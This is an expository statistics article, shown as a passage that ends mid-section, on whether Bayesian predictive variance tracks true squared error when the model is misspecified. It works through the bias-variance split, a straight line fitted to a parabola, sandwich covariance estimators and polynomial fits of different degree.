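# Whether Bayesian predictive variance matches true squared error when the model does not fit the target

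## Predictive variance, squared error and how they are linked

Regression is the estimation of a function from measurements of its values. The data are pairs of an input x and an output y, say the dose of a drug and a patient's blood pressure. The standard assumption is that each output equals the value of an unknown target function f* at that input, plus noise:

y = f*(x) + ε,

where ε averages zero and has variance s². A regression method turns such data into predictions at inputs that nobody has measured. Bayesian regression supplies a variance along with each prediction, and people commonly read that variance as an estimate of the prediction's squared error.

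The variance comes from a probability distribution over functions. Before seeing any data, the modeller chooses a prior, which gives more weight to some functions than to others. The functions with nonzero weight form the model class. The modeller also makes an assumption about the noise, usually that it is Gaussian with variance σ², which may differ from the true variance s². This assumption determines how probable the observed outputs are under each function. Bayes' rule multiplies that probability by the function's prior weight and rescales to give the posterior, the distribution over functions given the data. At an input x, the average value of the functions under the posterior is the posterior mean m(x), which serves as the prediction, and their spread around m(x) is the posterior variance v(x).

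*Regression*, the second chapter of Rasmussen and Williams's textbook on Gaussian processes, presents two versions of this model that turn out to be the same. One is a weighted sum of fixed functions of x, with a Gaussian prior on the weights: an intercept and a slope for a straight line, one weight per power of x for a polynomial. The other is the Gaussian process, a distribution over functions under which the values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. Its kernel k(x, x′) states how strongly the values at two inputs go together. Every model of the weighted-sum kind is a Gaussian process with a suitable kernel, and every kernel corresponds to a weighted sum, possibly with infinitely many terms. Both go by the name linear-Gaussian here. With a prior mean of zero, their predictions are

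m(x) = cᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹y and v(x) = k(x, x) − cᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹c,

where y lists the observed outputs, K holds the kernel values between all pairs of training inputs, c holds those between x and each training input, and I is the identity matrix. The variance starts at its prior value k(x, x), and the data take something off.

### Which variance goes with which error

The posterior variance v corresponds to (m − f*)², the squared distance between the prediction m and the target function f*. A new observation at x also includes its own noise, so its squared distance from m corresponds to the predictive variance v + σ². Much of the machine-learning literature calls v epistemic uncertainty and σ² aleatoric uncertainty. *Do You Understand Epistemic Uncertainty?* (Foglia, Bobbia and colleagues, 2025) uses the law of total variance to derive the same sum for Bayesian neural networks, as the average of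 the noise variances plus the variance of the candidate means.

Mixing up the pairs can suggest overconfidence that isn't there or hide a real mismatch. Take a model with v = 0.01 and a correct noise variance of 1. If the squared error against f* is also 0.01, the squared error against new observations averages 1.01, and dividing that by v wrongly suggests that the model is overconfident by a factor of about a hundred. The opposite mistake is harder to notice. Suppose the squared error against f* is 0.1, ten times v. Against new observations, the ratio of squared error to predictive variance is 1.1 to 1.01, which is close to 1 and looks excellent. Noisy test data can therefore hide a large mismatch in v, and outside simulations they are usually the only test data available.

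### Two decompositions that look alike

Fix the target function, the inputs and a test point x, and imagine collecting the outputs over and over with fresh noise. Each dataset yields its own prediction m. Write m̄ for the average of these predictions, and split the error:

m − f* = (m − m̄) + (m̄ − f*).

Now square both sides and average over datasets. The second bracket is a constant and the first averages zero, so their cross term vanishes, leaving

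E[(m − f*)²] = E[(m − m̄)²] + (m̄ − f*)².

This is the bias-variance decomposition. The first term on the right is the sampling variance, which is how much the prediction would vary if we drew the data again. The second is the squared bias. The error against a new observation has a third term, the noise variance s², which no method can remove.

The target appears only in the bias. *Tracing sources of epistemic uncertainty in deep learning predictions* (2026) writes out this split for neural networks, notes that the bias involves an unknown function whereas the variance involves only quantities calculated from the data, and then estimates the variance. This is reasonable as long as nobody mistakes the variance for the whole error. When a model is too simple for its target, the omitted bias term is larger than the variance.

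Bayesian inference has an equation of nearly the same shape. This time the dataset stays as it is, so m and v are plain numbers, and the random quantity is a function f picked from the posterior. Splitting f − f* into (f − m) + (m − f*), squaring, and averaging over the posterior gives

E[(f − f*)²] = (m − f*)² + v.

The left side is the average squared error from picking one plausible function at random and predicting with it. This exceeds the squared error of the posterior mean by v, so v is the extra error from picking at random and not part of the prediction's own error. The identity holds for any value of f*, so it does not link the size of v to the size of the prediction's squared error. With m = 2 and v = 0.01, the left side is 0.01 if the target value is 2 and 100.01 if it is 12.

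Estimating the first term from v requires an assumption about where f* comes from. If f* is a second, independent draw from the posterior, the expected value of (m − f*)² is v, by the definition of variance, and the left side of the identity comes to 2v. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) expresses the posterior variance as the posterior expectation of regret under squared loss, where regret is a predictor's loss minus that of the best possible predictor. This expectation is over the model's own posterior, so its bearing on actual errors depends on whether actual targets follow that distribution.

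### When the variance is right

In one situation they are. Suppose that f* is itself a random draw from the prior and that the noise has exactly the assumed distribution. The target and the dataset D then have precisely the joint distribution to which Bayes' rule applies, and the distribution of f* given D is the posterior by definition. Hence, for every dataset,

E[(m − f*)² | D] = v,

and averaging over datasets gives E[(m − f*)²] = E[v]. Adding σ² to both sides gives the version for new observations. Nothing in the argument requires anything to be Gaussian.

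In *Gaussian Process Regression with Mismatched Models*, Sollich calls the model the "student" and the process that generates the data the "teacher". The student has no access to the teacher's posterior, so its error estimate has to assume that the two posteriors are identical. If they are, the estimated error equals the true error, which is then the lowest average error that any method could reach on that problem.

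Even when the model matches the target, predictive variance equals squared error only on average. In a matched Gaussian model, (m − f*)/√v is standard normal, so the ratio of squared error to variance at a single input has a mean of 1, a median of about 0.45, and a 5% chance of exceeding 3.8. A ratio of 4 at one input is therefore weak evidence against a model, but an average ratio of 4 over hundreds of inputs is much stronger evidence, provided the errors are not too strongly correlated. Under a smooth prior, neighbouring inputs share most of their error, so a large test set may amount to only a handful of independent trials.

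The equality can fail when the model differs from the data-generating process. In *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026) distinguish the posterior that a model reports from a reference posterior, which results from applying Bayes' rule with the true prior and the true noise distribution. Averaged over the reference posterior, the squared error of a prediction is the reference posterior's variance plus the squared distance between the prediction and the reference mean. The reported v can miss both terms. They tested 17 methods of uncertainty estimation on the inputs of 13 real datasets, with outputs generated from known priors so that the reference posterior was available. Most of the estimates followed the reference variance more closely than the full expected error and missed the predictor's bias.

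In *Robust Prediction Variance Estimation for Gaussian Process Regression Under Covariance Smoothness Misspecification*, Rivera (2026) proves that the expected squared error of a Gaussian process with the wrong kernel exactly equals the error under the right kernel plus an excess, which measures how far the weights on the observations have moved from their best values. The excess is never negative, so a wrong kernel never predicts better on average than the right one. This result compares the wrong kernel's error with the lowest achievable error. The variance computed from the wrong kernel can still be larger or smaller than that kernel's actual error.

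### What the posterior variance contains

For linear-Gaussian models one can take v apart and see what is in it. The prediction is a weighted sum of the outputs, m = aᵀy, with weights a = (K + σ²I)⁻¹c. If the noise is as assumed, the sampling variance of this sum is σ²aᵀa, whatever the target. The bias is the same weighted sum of the target's values at the training inputs, less its value at x. Square that bias and average it over targets from the prior, and the kernel supplies all the terms: aᵀKa − 2aᵀc + k(x, x). Now add the two pieces and use (K + σ²I)a = c:

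σ²aᵀa + aᵀKa − 2aᵀc + k(x, x) = aᵀ(K + σ²I)a − 2aᵀc + k(x, x) = k(x, x) − aᵀc = v.

In words:

posterior variance = sampling variance + squared bias averaged over the prior.

A Bayesian variance therefore includes an allowance for bias, and the prior sets the size of that allowance before any outputs are observed. The actual bias depends on f*, which does not appear in the formula. Sollich's general expression for the average error, by contrast, averages the squared bias over the true distribution of targets rather than the assumed one. It also multiplies the sampling variance by s²/σ², the ratio of the true noise variance to the assumed one. When the two noise variances are equal and the two distributions are the same, the expression reduces to v.

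The simplest example has one unknown weight w, with prior mean 0 and variance 1, and one observation y = w + ε with noise variance 1. The posterior mean is y/2 and the posterior variance is 0.5. If we redrew the noise many times with w fixed, y/2 would have mean w/2 and variance 0.25, so its bias is −w/2 and its squared bias is w²/4. Under the prior, w² averages 1, so the squared bias averages 0.25 and the expected squared error is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, which equals the posterior variance. For a particular w, the expected squared error is 0.25 + w²/4, which equals 0.5 only when w = ±1.

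| True weight | Sampling variance | Squared bias | True expected squared error | Posterior variance | Error-to-variance ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 1 | 1.25 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 2.25 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 5 |

The model is underconfident for weights between −1 and 1, which make up 68% of the prior, and overconfident for all others. Averaged over the prior, the underconfidence and overconfidence cancel exactly. A weight of magnitude 3 or more occurs about once in 370 draws from this prior, so a fivefold error is rare as long as the weights in the application resemble draws from the prior. If they are typically around 3, errors of about that size are typical too.

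### The outputs do not enter

The predictive variance v does not depend on the observed output, even when that output suggests that the model is wrong. In the example, outputs of 0.1 and 10 give predictions of 0.05 and 5, both with variance 0.5. Under the model's assumptions, an observation has mean 0 and variance 2, so an output of 10 is about seven standard deviations from the mean. That is reason to doubt the prior or the noise assumption.

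In the general formula too, v(x) depends on the kernel, the inputs and the noise variance, but not on the outputs. The chapter *Regression* notes this as a property of the Gaussian distribution. One can therefore compute the variance before taking any measurements and plan them to make it small. But two targets measured at the same inputs receive identical error bars, even if one is a gentle slope and the other is highly irregular.

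All of this assumes fixed hyperparameters, the settings of the prior and the noise model. If the modeller estimates them from the data, as people often do with the noise variance of a straight line, v depends on the outputs, but only through a few numbers that usually apply to every input at once. The textbook chapter gives an example with data from a Gaussian process whose length-scale, the distance over which the function varies appreciably, is 1, and whose noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. Holding the length-scale at 3 and refitting the other settings raised the estimated noise standard deviation to 0.89, because the noise term absorbed the variation that the more slowly varying functions could not follow.

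### Wrong class, wrong prior, wrong noise

A model is misspecified in its class if no function in the class equals f*, as when the class contains only straight lines and the target is a curve. It is misspecified in its prior if the class contains f* but f* is very unlikely under the prior, like the weight of 3 above. It is misspecified in its noise if it assumes too small a variance, a constant variance when the variance changes with x, or independent errors when successive errors tend to be similar.

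The one-weight model shows how differently the three kinds of misfit behave. With n observations of the same weight, the posterior variance is 1/(n + 1). In the wrong-prior example, the true weight is 3. In the wrong-noise example, the true weight has a typical value of 1, and the true noise variance is 9 instead of the assumed 1. In the wrong-class example, the target is +1 on half of the inputs and −1 on the other half, with equal numbers of observations from each, but the model allows only a single constant. The ratios of expected squared error to posterior variance are as follows.

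| Observations | Wrong prior | Wrong noise variance | Wrong class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.7 | 8.3 | 11.9 |
| 100 | 1.1 | 8.9 | 102 |
| 1,000 | 1.0 | 9.0 | 1,002 |

In the first case, the data outweigh the prior and the mismatch disappears. In the second, error and variance shrink together, and the factor between them settles at s²/σ² = 9. The third case is the worst because the prediction settles near 0 and the squared error stays near 1 at every input while the variance keeps falling, so each new observation makes the reported variance more misleading. *Inference in the presence of model-form uncertainties* (2026) shows the same effect when a straight line is fitted to data from a sinusoid. As the data grow from 15 to 50 to 250 points, the posterior tightens around the wrong model.

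The "wrong prior" column shows a milder case than wrong priors in general. With a thousand observations of one weight, the prior has little effect, but a Gaussian process has in effect infinitely many weights, and a finite dataset never determines all of them. The distinction between class and prior is also less clear for a Gaussian process, because changing the kernel can change both which functions are possible and which are likely. *Further Understanding of a Local Gaussian Process Approximation* (2024) distinguishes a correct kernel function with incorrect parameter values from an incorrect kernel function, and also allows for non-Gaussian noise. Rivera regards a misspecified kernel as the norm in applications. A typical example is fitting a squared exponential kernel, whose functions are infinitely differentiable, to a rougher process.

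Approximate computation can also make the reported variance differ from the true error. Wizgall and colleagues list it with the other three causes, and it matters for neural networks because nobody can calculate their posteriors exactly. It is distinct from misspecification because it can occur even when the model's assumptions are good.

### What it takes for a variance to track the error

People who say that a variance tracks the error can mean several things, and a model may satisfy one and fail another.

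The weakest requirement is that the mean variance over a set of inputs equal the mean squared error over the same set. This is enough to judge a model's overall accuracy, for instance when deciding whether a fast approximation can replace a slow simulation. But it can hold even when the variance is too low on some inputs and too high on others. For example, if the variance is 1 on half of the inputs and 3 on the other half, while the mean squared errors are 3 and 1 respectively, both averages are 2 even though the variance is lower where the error is higher.

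Pernot (2023), in *Calibration in Machine Learning Uncertainty Quantification*, found a milder case in real data. A neural network had predicted the atomization energies of 13,885 molecules, and its variances had already been recalibrated. The squared error divided by the reported variance averaged 0.96, close to the ideal of 1. But the uncertainties were probably too large for molecules lighter than the main group and slightly too small for heavier ones.

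The ratio of squared error to predicted variance also depends on how one averages. *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores* (2025) computes the ratio for each sample before averaging, so 1 is a match and 10 means a squared error ten times the predicted variance. The result can differ considerably from the ratio of the two averages. For example, if one input has squared error 1 and variance 1, and another has squared error 0.1 and variance 0.01, the ratio of averages is 1.09 and the average of ratios is 5.5. Inputs with large errors dominate the ratio of averages, while inputs with tiny predicted variances dominate the average of ratios.

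A stricter requirement is that the mean squared error among inputs with the same reported variance equal that variance. Levi, Gispan and colleagues (2019) propose this as the definition of calibration for regression in *Evaluating and Calibrating Uncertainty Prediction in Regression Tasks*. Because two inputs rarely have exactly the same reported variance, they sort the inputs by variance, divide them into bins, and compare the mean variance with the mean squared error in each bin. They developed this definition in opposition to an earlier one, which requires only that the observed outputs fall below each predicted percentile as often as they should over the whole dataset. They show with an analytic example that random error bars, unrelated to the data, can pass that test.

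Their example is the Kalman filter, an algorithm that tracks a moving object by combining a running estimate of its position with each new measurement, giving more weight to whichever has the smaller variance. The variances therefore have to be the right size. Suppose the running estimate and the measurement both have a true error variance of 1, but the detector reports 0.1 for the measurement. The filter then gives the measurement a weight of 0.91, when 0.5 would be best. The combined estimate has an expected squared error of 0.83, but the filter reports a variance of 0.09.

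A model that reports the same variance everywhere meets this demand as long as the overall average is right, so Levi and colleagues also measure how much the reported variances differ. Meeting the demand also does not guarantee calibration at a given input. Foglia and colleagues describe a model that cannot distinguish positive from negative inputs. Its errors on the two sides cancel, so it counts as calibrated even though it is wrong on both. Pernot accordingly treats calibration given the inputs as a separate target from calibration given the variance, and considers it the one that users of a model mainly care about.

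The remaining sense requires only that inputs with larger variances have larger errors. This is enough for selective prediction, in which a system answers on the fraction of inputs with the lowest uncertainty scores and passes the rest to a person or a slower method. Any transformation of the scores that preserves their order leaves the selection unchanged. In a linear-Gaussian model, for example, multiplying the prior variance and the noise variance by the same factor q multiplies every v by q but leaves the weights a, and therefore the predictions, unchanged. The error-to-variance ratio can thus take any positive value without affecting the order of the variances. For the same reason, a single correction factor fitted on held-out data, which Levi and colleagues recommend, can correct the average ratio but not a wrong order.

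The correct ranking of inputs also depends on which error is meant. The best score for total error on new observations includes the noise, while the best score for error against f* excludes it, so the two can select different inputs when the noise varies across inputs. Paplhám and colleagues compared fourteen methods on datasets with repeated human labels, which approximate the true distribution of outputs at each input. They scored each method on how well it identified inputs with high regret, and on other common tests of uncertainty, such as detecting inputs from a different distribution. Some pairs of methods ranked in opposite orders on different criteria, and the best method on one criterion came last on another.

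## A straight line fitted to a curve

A straight line fitted to a parabola is the simplest example of a model class that is too simple for its target. The target is f*(x) = x², with inputs spread uniformly between −1 and 1. The noise variance is 0.01, so the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, while the curve ranges from 0 to 1. The model is y = a + bx + ε, with the correct noise variance and a flat prior on the intercept a and the slope b, which favors no line over any other. The model is wrong only in that no straight line equals x².

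Under a flat prior the posterior mean is the ordinary least-squares line. As the data grow, it approaches the line with the smallest mean squared distance from the curve. The slope of that line is E[x·x²]/E[x²], which is zero because the parabola is symmetric, and its height is the average of x², which is 1/3. The best line is therefore the constant 1/3, and the approximation error is

E[(x² − 1/3)²] = 1/5 − 1/9 = 4/45 ≈ 0.089.

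The posterior variance, for n inputs that fill the interval evenly, is

v(x) = (0.01/n)(1 + 3x²).

The 1 comes from uncertainty about the line's height, and the 3x² comes from uncertainty about its slope, which matters more the farther x is from the middle. Over the interval, v averages 0.02/n, or 0.0002 with a hundred observations, so the squared error is about 440 times the variance. The squared error stays near 0.089 while the variance falls as 1/n, so the ratio grows in proportion to n, reaching about 4,400 with a thousand observations and 44,000 with ten thousand.

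A Bayesian variance normally includes an allowance for bias, but here that allowance is exactly zero. The prior contains only straight lines, and least squares is unbiased when the target is a straight line. So v consists entirely of sampling variance and does not include the misfit. Berk, Buja and colleagues (2018) conclude more generally in *Assumption Lean Regression* that when the truth is curved, a linear equation cannot give consistent predictions at a chosen x, because the gap between the curve and the best line there does not shrink as the sample grows.

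### Point by point

Individual values vary a good deal around the average. In the table below, the two middle columns compare the squared distance between the best line and the curve with the posterior variance at n = 100. The last two columns are for new observations at large n, with the noise variance estimated from the data.

| Input | Squared distance, best line to curve | Posterior variance, noise known | Squared error on new observations | Predictive variance, noise estimated |
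|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.111 | 0.0001 | 0.121 | 0.099 |
| ±0.58 | 0 | 0.0002 | 0.010 | 0.099 |
| ±1 | 0.444 | 0.0004 | 0.454 | 0.099 |
| Average | 0.089 | 0.0002 | 0.099 | 0.099 |

The best line crosses the curve near x = ±0.58, where the posterior variance roughly matches the true squared error. In the middle and at the ends, the curve lies about 33 posterior standard deviations from the line.

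Ranking the inputs by variance partly matches ranking them by error. Both are largest at the ends of the interval, and their correlation across it is 0.60. A system that answered only on the half of the inputs with the lowest variance, those between −0.5 and 0.5, would cut its mean squared error from 0.089 to 0.068. But if it answered only on the tenth with the lowest variance, its error would be 0.109, worse than answering everywhere. Between 0 and 0.58, the variance rises while the error falls to zero.

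The limited agreement between predictive variance and squared error comes from the geometry. A line's predictive variance is always largest at the edge of the data, and a parabola happens to diverge from a line fastest there. If the target were instead flat except for a narrow bump in the middle, the variances would be the same, but the largest errors would be at the inputs with the smallest variances.

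### When the noise estimate absorbs the misfit

People who fit a line rarely know the noise variance in advance, so they estimate it from the residuals, the vertical distances between the observations and the fitted line. In this example the mean squared residual approaches 0.01 + 0.089 = 0.099, about ten times the true noise variance, because the formula cannot separate scatter around the curve from the curve's departure from the line. Buja, Berk and colleagues (2014), in *Models as Approximations, Part I*, write the mean squared residual at a given x as the squared misfit at x plus the noise variance at x. Someone who ignores the misfit treats this sum as noise with the same variance at every x.

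The inflated estimate also multiplies the posterior variance by ten, to an average of 0.002 at n = 100. The ratio for the target function drops from about 440 to about 45, but it still grows with n. For new observations, the predictive variance and the mean squared error are both about 0.10, and they stay equal as n grows. The model now does very well by the weakest standard of calibration, which requires only that these two averages be equal.

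The predictive variance is still wrong nearly everywhere. Near x = 0.58 it is about ten times too large, because the true noise is the only source of error there. At the ends it is less than a quarter of the true squared error. The usual 95% prediction interval, 1.96 standard deviations to either side, extends 0.62 above and below the line. It contains about 31% of new observations at the ends but about 96% over the whole range of x, so a test of overall coverage would not detect the problem.

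Berk and colleagues make the overall figure reliable without trusting the model. They multiply the width of the usual interval by a factor chosen so that the desired share of the training observations falls inside. In large samples, the same share of future observations also falls inside, on average over the future inputs, provided those inputs follow the same distribution as the training inputs. If every new input in the example instead had a magnitude above 0.8, the mean squared error would be 0.25, while the predictive variance would be about 0.10.

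Buja and colleagues show that the best line depends on the distribution of the inputs if and only if the true relation is nonlinear. With inputs between 0 and 1 instead of −1 and 1, the best line for the same parabola is x − 1/6, with a slope of one instead of zero. Its approximation error is 1/180, or 0.0056, which is a sixteenth of the earlier value and about half the noise variance. Over this range the line looks like a reasonable model, and a plot of a few dozen noisy points might not reveal the curve. At x = −1, however, the line predicts −1.17 where the true value is 1. The squared error there is 4.7, while the posterior variance from a hundred observations, with the correct noise variance, is 0.003.

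### Where the posterior settles

The same behaviour occurs with targets other than parabolas. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, prove that when the true distribution of the data lies outside the model, the posterior concentrates, under suitable conditions, on the member of the model closest to it. Closeness here is measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average amount by which the log-probability of the data under the truth exceeds that under the model. In regression with assumed Gaussian noise, minimising this divergence is the same as minimising the mean squared distance from the target function, so the posterior settles on the least-squares approximation, which for the parabola is the constant 1/3. In a smooth model with finitely many parameters, the posterior's distance from that point shrinks as 1/√n, the same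 rate as when the model is correct.

Their theorem distinguishes a wrong class from a wrong noise distribution. If the class contains the target, a modeller who wrongly assumes Gaussian noise still eventually recovers the target function, provided the true noise has mean zero and tails that are not too heavy. If the class does not contain the target, the assumed noise affects which approximation counts as best. Assuming Laplace noise, whose log-probability falls with the absolute error instead of the squared error, lowers the best line for the parabola from 1/3 to about 0.26, because the posterior now fits a median instead of a mean.

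*The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2012) deals with the posterior's width. By the standard Bernstein-von Mises theorem, if the model is correct and smooth and there is enough data, the posterior is approximately Gaussian, with the same spread that the parameter estimate would show over repeated datasets. A 95% posterior interval then contains the true parameter in about 95% of datasets. Under misspecification, the posterior is still approximately Gaussian and centred on the usual estimate of the best parameter value, but its spread need not match the estimate's sampling variance.

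In their example, a modeller estimates the mean of a Gaussian and wrongly assumes its variance is 1. The posterior interval's half-width is then proportional to 1/√n instead of σ/√n, where σ is the true standard deviation, so its coverage can be anywhere between 0 and 1, depending on σ. If the true variance is 9, a nominal 95% interval contains the true mean 49% of the time, whatever the sample size.

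### The sandwich formula

For the straight line, both spreads are easy to write down. Let z be the column (1, x)ᵀ and let δ be the difference between an observation and the best line. The weights of the fitted line, its intercept and slope, then have in large samples the sampling covariance

(1/n) E[zzᵀ]⁻¹ E[δ²zzᵀ] E[zzᵀ]⁻¹,

whereas the posterior covariance, once the noise variance has been estimated, is

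(1/n) E[δ²] E[zzᵀ]⁻¹.

Statisticians call the first expression the sandwich because it has the same matrix on both sides of another. It does not contain the assumed noise variance. When the true relation is a line and the noise has the same variance at every x, the mean of δ² does not depend on x. The middle matrix then becomes E[δ²]E[zzᵀ], and the two expressions match.

In the example they agree on the intercept, whose variance is 0.099/n in both. On the slope they differ. The sandwich gives

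E[δ²x²] / (n E[x²]²) = 0.0499 / (0.1111n) ≈ 0.45/n,

and the posterior 0.30/n. The slope varies more than the posterior variance implies because the largest residuals occur at the ends of the interval, and an observation at the ends tilts the line most. Had the misfit been concentrated in the middle, the posterior variance would have been too large instead.

Only 0.03/n of the slope's variance comes from noise. The other 0.42/n comes from curvature, because the fitted line depends on where the random inputs fall along the fixed curve. The line tilts up when a sample happens to have more points on the right-hand arm of the parabola, and down when it has more on the left. This would happen even if every observation were exact. Buja and colleagues call it a conspiracy of nonlinearity and random inputs, and they split the sampling variance into these two parts for any linear regression.

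In real data, the usual standard errors can be too large or too small. Buja and colleagues regressed homelessness in 505 Los Angeles census tracts on income, building use and other characteristics. The sandwich standard errors ranged from 0.58 to 1.84 times the usual ones. The estimate for the share of industrial property was 2.8 standard errors from zero by the usual formula and 1.5 by the sandwich, so it was significant at the 5% level only by the usual formula.

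The sandwich correction accounts for how far the fitted line is likely to be from the best line, but not for how far the best line is from the curve. At n = 100, replacing the posterior covariance with the sandwich covariance raises the average variance of the fitted line from about 0.0020 to 0.0025, while the line's squared error against the target remains about 0.09.

If an experimenter always measures at the same evenly spaced points, the curvature no longer adds sampling variance, and the variance of the fitted slope is 0.03/n. This exactly equals the slope's posterior variance in the original model, which has a known noise variance of 0.01. That model's variance is therefore exactly right as a measure of uncertainty about the best line, but it is still about 440 times too small as an estimate of the error.

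### Bayesian versions of the sandwich

The sandwich comes from frequentist statistics, where uncertainty means how much an estimate would vary over repeated datasets, and for a long time it had no Bayesian counterpart. Szpiro, Rice and Lumley (2010) derived one in *Model-robust regression and a Bayesian “sandwich” estimator*. They estimate the best straight line without assuming that the mean of y is linear in x. They put a very flexible prior on the mean and noise variance of y at each x, and on the distribution of the inputs. Each posterior draw is then a possible curve together with a possible population of inputs. They compute the least-squares line through each curve. The spread of these lines is the uncertainty about the best line, and in large samples it equals the sandwich.

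Their simulations included a curved target with equal noise everywhere. With random inputs, nominal 95% intervals from the ordinary linear model covered the best slope about 92% or 93% of the time, and the new intervals covered it 95% of the time. With fixed inputs, the ordinary and classical sandwich intervals were both too wide, covering the best slope in at least 99% of simulations, because they still included variation that fixed inputs do not have. The Bayesian version of the sandwich can treat the inputs as fixed, and it then covered the best slope about 96% of the time.

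A less demanding approach keeps the ordinary model and adjusts its variance afterwards. Li and Rice (2022), in *A Bayesian 'sandwich' for variance estimation and hypothesis testing*, define a loss function that penalises both errors in the estimate and a poor fit of the model to the data. The best report under this loss is the usual posterior mean, with the posterior variance multiplied by a measure of the lack of fit. They tested this by fitting a line to the quadratic x + 2x², with inputs between 0 and 3 and a noise variance of 1. With a hundred observations, the slope estimates had a standard deviation of 0.223 over repeated datasets. The posterior standard deviation averaged 0.197 and the adjusted one 0.231, which is closer. With or without the adjustment, though, the average variance of the fitted line is below 0.07, far less than the best line's mean squared distance from the quadratic,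 which is 1.8.

The adjustment can also reduce the posterior standard deviation. In Li and Rice's regression of blood pressure on age and sex in 200 adults, it lowered the intercept's standard deviation from 2.31 to 1.77.

Luo and Ji (2026), in *Robust Standard Errors for Bayesian Posterior Functionals via the Infinitesimal Jackknife*, get the same kind of correction from posterior samples that an analyst already has. The infinitesimal jackknife asks how much an estimate would change if one observation counted slightly more. For a posterior mean, that sensitivity is the covariance, across the posterior samples, between the log-probability of the observation and the quantity of interest. The spread of the sensitivities over all observations gives the standard error. For the straight line with a fixed noise variance one can do the calculation by hand. The covariance for observation i is its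 residual rᵢ times (ZᵀZ)⁻¹zᵢ, where the rows of Z are the zᵢᵀ, and summing the squares gives

(ZᵀZ)⁻¹ (Σ rᵢ²zᵢzᵢᵀ) (ZᵀZ)⁻¹,

which is the sandwich again, with sample averages in place of expectations.

The method is convenient because the same few lines of code work for quantities whose sandwich formula would be tedious to derive. Luo and Ji tested it on several quantities that psychologists commonly report, such as indirect effects and the share of variance explained, with heavy-tailed noise whose size depended on the predictors. The posterior standard deviation was substantially too small throughout. The jackknife agreed closely with the bootstrap, which refits the model to resampled datasets. Luo and Ji estimate that 200 bootstrap refits take about sixty times as much computation as the jackknife. When the model was correct, all three methods agreed. *Variational bagging* (2025) addresses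 the same mismatch between the posterior covariance and the sandwich with bagging, which combines the results from many resampled datasets.

A cruder remedy is to raise the likelihood to a power w below 1, which makes every observation count for less and widens the posterior. Jewson (2026) notes in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, a review, that a single w cannot in general match the sandwich variance for all parameters at once. For the parabola, for example, with the noise variance fixed at 0.01, the intercept needs a w of 0.10 and the slope a w of 0.07. The posterior would need a w of about 0.002 at n = 100 to also cover the distance from the line to the curve, as some posteriors for interatomic potentials are designed to do, and w would have to shrink with each further observation.

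### When the best line is the quantity wanted

A defender of the straight line may argue that it is meant to describe how y changes with x overall, not to reproduce the curve. On this view, the best line is the target, so there is no misfit. The posterior is centred in the right place, and a sandwich covariance estimate corrects its width.

Berk and colleagues argue for this view on practical grounds. An analyst who keeps transforming variables and adding terms until the diagnostics look clean has used the data to choose the model, and the standard errors computed afterwards do not account for that search. Sometimes the variables that would repair the model were never measured, or a transformation would destroy the meaning of the units. The slope of the best line can also be interpreted, even when the truth is not linear, as the average slope between pairs of observations, with more weight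 on pairs that are far apart.

The statistician David Freedman objected that a robust standard error is of little use when nobody can interpret the parameter it belongs to. Szpiro and colleagues reply that they define the parameter in advance, as the least-squares line through the true mean, and recommend it only where the data show a dominant linear trend. Their own application meets that condition. Among 6,918 members of a subsidised health plan in Washington State, annual outpatient costs rose by about 16 dollars for each year of age, though the relation was not quite straight. The usual standard error was 1.25 dollars, and the robust ones were about 1.70 dollars.

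The line joining two points on the parabola, at x and x′, has slope x + x′, which is positive when both points are on the right, negative when both are on the left, and zero on average. An analyst with a hundred observations would report a slope near zero with a standard error of 0.07. This correctly describes the best line, but a reader would conclude that y has little to do with x, even though x² accounts for 90% of the variance in y.

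## Polynomials of different degree fitted to one target

A straight line is a polynomial of degree 1. Raising the degree while keeping the target fixed gives models that are first too simple for the target, then right, then too complex.

The target here is a cubic, which an experimenter measures at 25 evenly spaced inputs. The calculation is easiest with orthonormal polynomials φ₀, φ₁, φ₂ and so on, where φⱼ has degree j. On these 25 inputs, each has a mean square of 1, and the product of any two different ones averages zero. The target is

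f* = φ₀ + φ₁ + φ₂ + φ₃,

with four coefficients of size 1 and a mean square of 4. A model of degree d gives φ₀ to φ_d independent coefficients, each with a Gaussian prior of mean 0 and variance t², and it has the correct noise variance s². To begin with, t² = 1.

### The error of one coefficient

The least-squares estimate ŵ of a coefficient is the average of y times its polynomial over the 25 inputs. It equals the true coefficient w* plus noise of variance s²/n. Because the polynomials are orthogonal on these inputs, a term missing from the model does not disturb the estimates of the others, as it can when the inputs are random. The posterior mean shrinks ŵ towards zero by the factor

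L = nt²/(nt² + s²),

which lies between 0 and 1 and is larger when the data are strong relative to the prior. The posterior variance of the coefficient is

predicted error = Ls²/n.

The actual error is Lŵ − w* = L(ŵ − w*) − (1 − L)w*. Squaring this and averaging over the noise gives

true error = L²s²/n + (1 − L)²w*².

The first term is sampling variance, and the second is squared bias from shrinkage. For a coefficient that the model omits, the predicted error is zero and the true error is w*². Summing these errors over the coefficients gives the averages over the 25 inputs.

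| Degree | Predicted, noise variance 1 | True, noise variance 1 | Ratio | Predicted, noise variance 25 | True, noise variance 25 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.077 | 2.08 | 27 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 0.154 | 0.154 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 9 | 0.385 | 0.376 | 0.98 | 5 | 3.5 | 0.7 |

With the larger noise variance, the straight line predicts better than the polynomial of degree 9, even though its predictive variance is only a third of its true squared error. So a model can predict better than another even when its variance is less accurate. An analyst who compared the reported variances, 1 for the line and 5 for the polynomial, would pick the better predictor here but greatly overestimate its advantage.

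### Missing terms and superfluous terms

Dividing the true error of an included coefficient by its predicted error gives

ratio = L + (1 − L)w*²/t².

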